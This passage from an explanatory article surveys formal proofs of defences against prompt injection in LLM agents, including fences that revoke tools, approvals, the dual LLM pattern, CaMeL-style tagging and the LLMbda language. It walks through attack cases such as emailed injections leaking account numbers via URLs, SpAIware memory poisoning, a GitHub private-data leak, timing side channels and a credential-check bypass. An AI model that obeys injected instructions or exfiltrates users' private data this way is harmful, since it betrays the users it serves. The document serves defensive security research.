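2. The agent reads the email, which contains an injection.
3. The model obeys the injection and asks to open a page on the attacker's website, with the account number in the web address.
4. The agent shows Alice the summary.

The reference agent never opens a page, so the injection caused the leak. A fence prevents this leak by revoking certain tools when untrusted content arrives. If the agent loses its web tool at step 2, the policy enforcer refuses the request at step 3 and the attacker sees nothing.

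The fence theorem generalises this result to every plan. An agent with a fence is relatively secure under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read.
- Nothing restores those tools afterwards.
- Each injection the model obeys leads to a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule that the attacker chose in advance. It can put secrets in the call, but it can't look at a secret, or at the policy enforcer's response, to decide whether to obey.

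The proof relies on a refused call changing nothing the attacker can see. The reference agent can wait while the real agent makes its injected call, and then both continue with the same plan. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, emails and visible messages. This matching is stronger than relative security requires, and it also satisfies the uniform version.

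The timing of the fence matters. In three examples, the plan itself revokes the tool for sending messages.

| Example | When the plan revokes the tool | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Early fence | Before reading the email | Nothing |
| Middle fence | After reading the email but before reading a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Late fence | After reading the email and then the secret | The secret |

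The middle fence may be unsafe even though the agent hasn't yet read the secret, because the agent may hold other private data from an earlier session. Processors also use fences, which make them stop guessing until they know which instructions come next. Derrick and colleagues recommend placing those fences as late as possible, to preserve the time saved by guessing. An agent needs its fence earlier, because an injection adds its own call and the model may make that call at any point after reading the email.

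The condition on restoring tools matters for agents that run continuously. One example agent reads a private report each day, posts it to Alice's own workspace and then reads an email. Each new report restores the tool for sending messages, but yesterday's email is still in the prompt, so the model can follow instructions in it and send out today's report. Starting a new session with an empty prompt for each report prevents this. The proof for such agents also requires that the model can't keep following injected instructions forever.

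The single-call condition excludes injections that run their own small program. In one example, the fence revokes the web tool, but the agent keeps its messaging tool because the plan has to send the attacker's email back. Without calling any tool, the injected program overwrites the stored email with a secret, which the plan then sends. A fence works again if the program can't change the plan's data and the fence also covers everything the program might read.

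### An agent that does nothing also passes

A policy enforcer that refuses every call makes any agent secure relative to the reference agent. The reference agent has the same enforcer, so it can't do anything either, and the comparison doesn't show that the agent is useless. Dongol therefore says developers must check separately whether an agent can still complete its tasks.

A fence does little harm when Alice only wants a summary, but it would stop the bill-paying agent from paying once it had opened the email. In a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a stranger's message in a public project led an agent to publish data from private projects in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A fence on pull requests would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked any pull request the user wanted.

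The fence corresponds to the FIDES rule that blocks consequential calls once the conversation contains untrusted text. The theorem shows that such a rule can prevent added leaks, but it gives no reason to expect agents to complete more tasks than they did in the FIDES tests.

An agent can also stop satisfying relative security when a developer removes a tool, even if it leaks no more than before. Suppose a plan calls for sending a secret to the attacker with a messaging tool, and an injection makes the agent send the same secret through a web request. The agent passes because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If the developer revokes the messaging tool, the reference agent stops leaking the secret, but the real agent still sends it through the web request and now fails. A failure therefore doesn't always mean that a change made the agent less safe.

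### Approving a tool or an exact message

An approval lets the agent use a tool after it has read untrusted content, which a fence doesn't allow. Suppose the agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply. If her approval covers the next use of the messaging tool, whatever the message contains, the model can then follow an injected instruction and send another message before the plan sends her reply. That message can contain private data. It also uses up the approval, so the policy enforcer refuses Alice's reply.

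If Alice approves the exact arguments, an injected message can go out only if it is identical to her reply. Someone who sees only the content and order of messages then learns nothing from the injection, because exactly one message arrives and it always contains what Alice approved. Dongol proves this for every injection that tries to send a message, as long as the model doesn't obey forever.

An attacker who can also measure timing may still learn something. Suppose the injection makes the agent try to send a private value.

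| Private value | Injected message | Alice's reply reaches the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Different from Alice's reply | Refused | At the planned step |
| Identical to Alice's reply | Allowed, and uses up the approval | One step early |

The message is the same in both cases, but its timing reveals whether the private value matches the reply. This leak would usually be small, because a secret is rarely identical to a message that someone has agreed to send.

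A message count can also reveal information. For example, suppose an agent can open only a newsletter's web page. An injection could make it request that page if a secret is 0, and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see requests for the newsletter could then tell whether the secret is 0 by whether the agent requests it.

The analysis that includes timing detects this, but the one based on messages alone doesn't, because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads. This gap matters for lists of permitted addresses, but not for the fence, which blocks every injected call.

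### Three results for the dual LLM pattern

In the dual LLM pattern, an injection can't add a tool call but can still change the quarantined model's answer. Dongol examines three plans in which the attacker controls that answer completely.

The first is the plan described earlier, in which an injection makes the quarantined model quote Alice's private notes in a reply to the attacker. This plan fails the test because the reference agent's reply depends only on the email.

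In the second plan, the software tags the notes as private, as CaMeL does. Any answer based on private data is also private, and the policy enforcer refuses to send private values to the attacker. This plan is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does. But because the model read the notes, its drafted reply always counts as private. The policy enforcer therefore refuses even an honest reply, so the proof covers an agent that never sends the attacker anything.

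Even this plan can leak information if the attacker sees the text of a refused reply, though seeing only which tool the agent tried to use is harmless in this example.

The third plan keeps the tags but sends only the number 1 or 0, depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public constants in the plan, so every message passes the tag check. An injection can make the quarantined model base its answer on the notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them from the number. The reference agent's choice depends only on the email, so this is an added leak. The plan still satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces, because the messages themselves contain no private text.

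The fake cookie notices that misled NOVA also worked by determining which branch it took, but they caused a wrong click instead of a leak. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent leaks through branches by tagging values with the conditions they depend on. Dongol didn't model it, so these results neither support nor refute it.

### What the computer checked and what it assumed

Dongol gives results for 25 example agents, some secure and some not. The definitions, theorems and examples take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Claude Code helped write the proofs.

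Isabelle's checks make an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but they can't show that the definitions describe a real agent. The examples are also small test cases rather than complete versions of the defences they represent. To rely on a theorem, a developer has to make sure the actual system meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | A model that chooses each step itself |
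| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read passes through the policy enforcer | A browser that the enforcer doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the prompt only after the enforcer has allowed the read | Software that loads a page before checking it |
| Silent refusals | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | A visible error message or public log |
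| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps or the enforcer's state | An answer that loads outside content when the user views it, as in EchoLeak |
| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted content | Long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the agent trusts | A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

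SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, broke the assumption about fresh sessions. A hostile document or web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction made it send the user's messages to the attacker in later conversations. Clearing the prompt between conversations didn't help, because ChatGPT reloaded the memory each time. In Dongol's model of the attack, the solution is to treat the memory as untrusted, so that loading it triggers the fence.

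Other risks are outside the framework. It doesn't cover multi-agent systems, so it doesn't address the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. It assumes the planner understood the request and wrote a correct plan. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine the attacker runs, because the attacker could read private data in the query and choose the reply accordingly.

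Malicious tool descriptions are officially out of scope too, but Dongol models two reported attacks that used them, treating the descriptions as untrusted content that the agent reads first. The fence therefore has to take effect at the start and leave only the tool that Alice's task needs. Revoking only the malicious developer's tools isn't enough, because one of the attacks misuses a trusted email tool. These examples show that a fence can help, but they assume that Alice's plan is correct. In a real agent, the planner may choose its steps after reading the descriptions, which is the problem ACE is meant to solve.

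### Harmful actions that leak nothing

The first framework also leaves out harmful actions that reveal no private data. If an injection makes an agent pay the attacker a fixed sum, the attacker learns nothing, so the agent can still count as relatively secure. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, adds a second test, relative integrity, which considers the sequence of trusted inputs and actions in a run. If the attacker can change that sequence in the real agent, they must also be able to produce the new sequence in the reference agent with the same trusted inputs.

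Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email.

| What the invoice makes the agent do | Could an invoice make the reference agent do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Bob the stated amount | Yes | Passes |
| Pay the attacker instead of Bob | Yes, if it simply names the attacker as payee | Passes |
| Pay Bob and also the attacker | No, the plan makes only one payment | Fails |
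| Pay Bob and delete his email | No, the plan never deletes anything | Fails |

The second row is the false account number again. Under relative integrity, this isn't a failure of separation, because the reference agent would make the same payment after reading an ordinary false invoice. Dongol proposes correcting the plan, for example by adding a check that the payee is one of the user's contacts, and verifying that check on the reference agent. If the real agent has relative integrity, the check also holds wherever the attacker could have changed what the real agent does.

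The two tests often give different results for the same defence. Dongol proves the fence secure in general, but most of the other results below concern one small example and a particular attack.

| Defence | Prevents added leaks | Prevents added actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Fence after the first untrusted read | No | No |
| List of permitted arguments | Yes | No |
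| Approval of a tool | No | No |
| Approval of an exact call | Yes | Yes |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Dual LLM without tags | No | Yes |
| Dual LLM with tags | Yes | Yes |

A list of permitted web addresses can keep private data out of a request, but it can't stop the agent from opening a permitted page that the user never asked for. The dual LLM pattern without tags stops an injection from adding a message, but not from putting private notes into one that the agent was already going to send. Marking untrusted text can't guarantee protection against either unrequested actions or leaks of private data, because the attacker controls which marked text the model follows. It may still work well with a model that usually ignores instructions in marked text.

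In the follow-up, Dongol also analyses one of AgentDojo's banking attacks, in which a bill makes the agent send an extra payment to the attacker. A fence prevents the extra payment but also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of known billers lets the agent pay the bill but blocks payments to any other account, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

An agent can pass both tests and still have a serious flaw. In one example, a support agent uses a quarantined model to check whether an email contains the right customer credential, and sends the order details if the check passes. An injection makes the check pass without the credential. The agent passes the leak test because the reference agent already reveals whether a credential is correct. It passes the integrity test because an honest customer would get the same reply. But one injected email can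 obtain every customer's order details, which no single email to the reference agent could do.

Dongol therefore proposes a third property, relative robustness. It requires relative integrity and also requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both a leak and the actions that accompany it. The support agent does not have this property. The solution is for ordinary software to compare the credentials, while the quarantined model only extracts the one in the email.

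Real data suggests the flaw is plausible. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players wrote prompts that told a model to grant access only to someone with the right code. Players tried one 18-character input on 77 working defences, and it got past 43 of them. The game's accounts held no private data, so Dongol added invented records to show what a similar system could leak.

### A proof about the software itself

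Users of PlanTERS still have to show that a real agent matches its mathematical description. Garby and colleagues narrow the gap between the two with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Their theorems, verified with the proof checker Lean, apply directly to the software that runs LLMbda programs and calls the language model.

The proof establishes a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code during a task, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a plan fixed in advance. A program can relabel untrusted data as trusted, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find, and relabeling doesn't weaken the protection of private data. The guarantee doesn't cover what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes.

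On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorem guarantees that the software tracks and checks labels correctly, but developers still decide what the labels permit, so it doesn't rule out every attack. For example, an LLMbda agent could send Alice's calendar to a stranger only if a policy allowed it or an explicit command relabeled the calendar as public.
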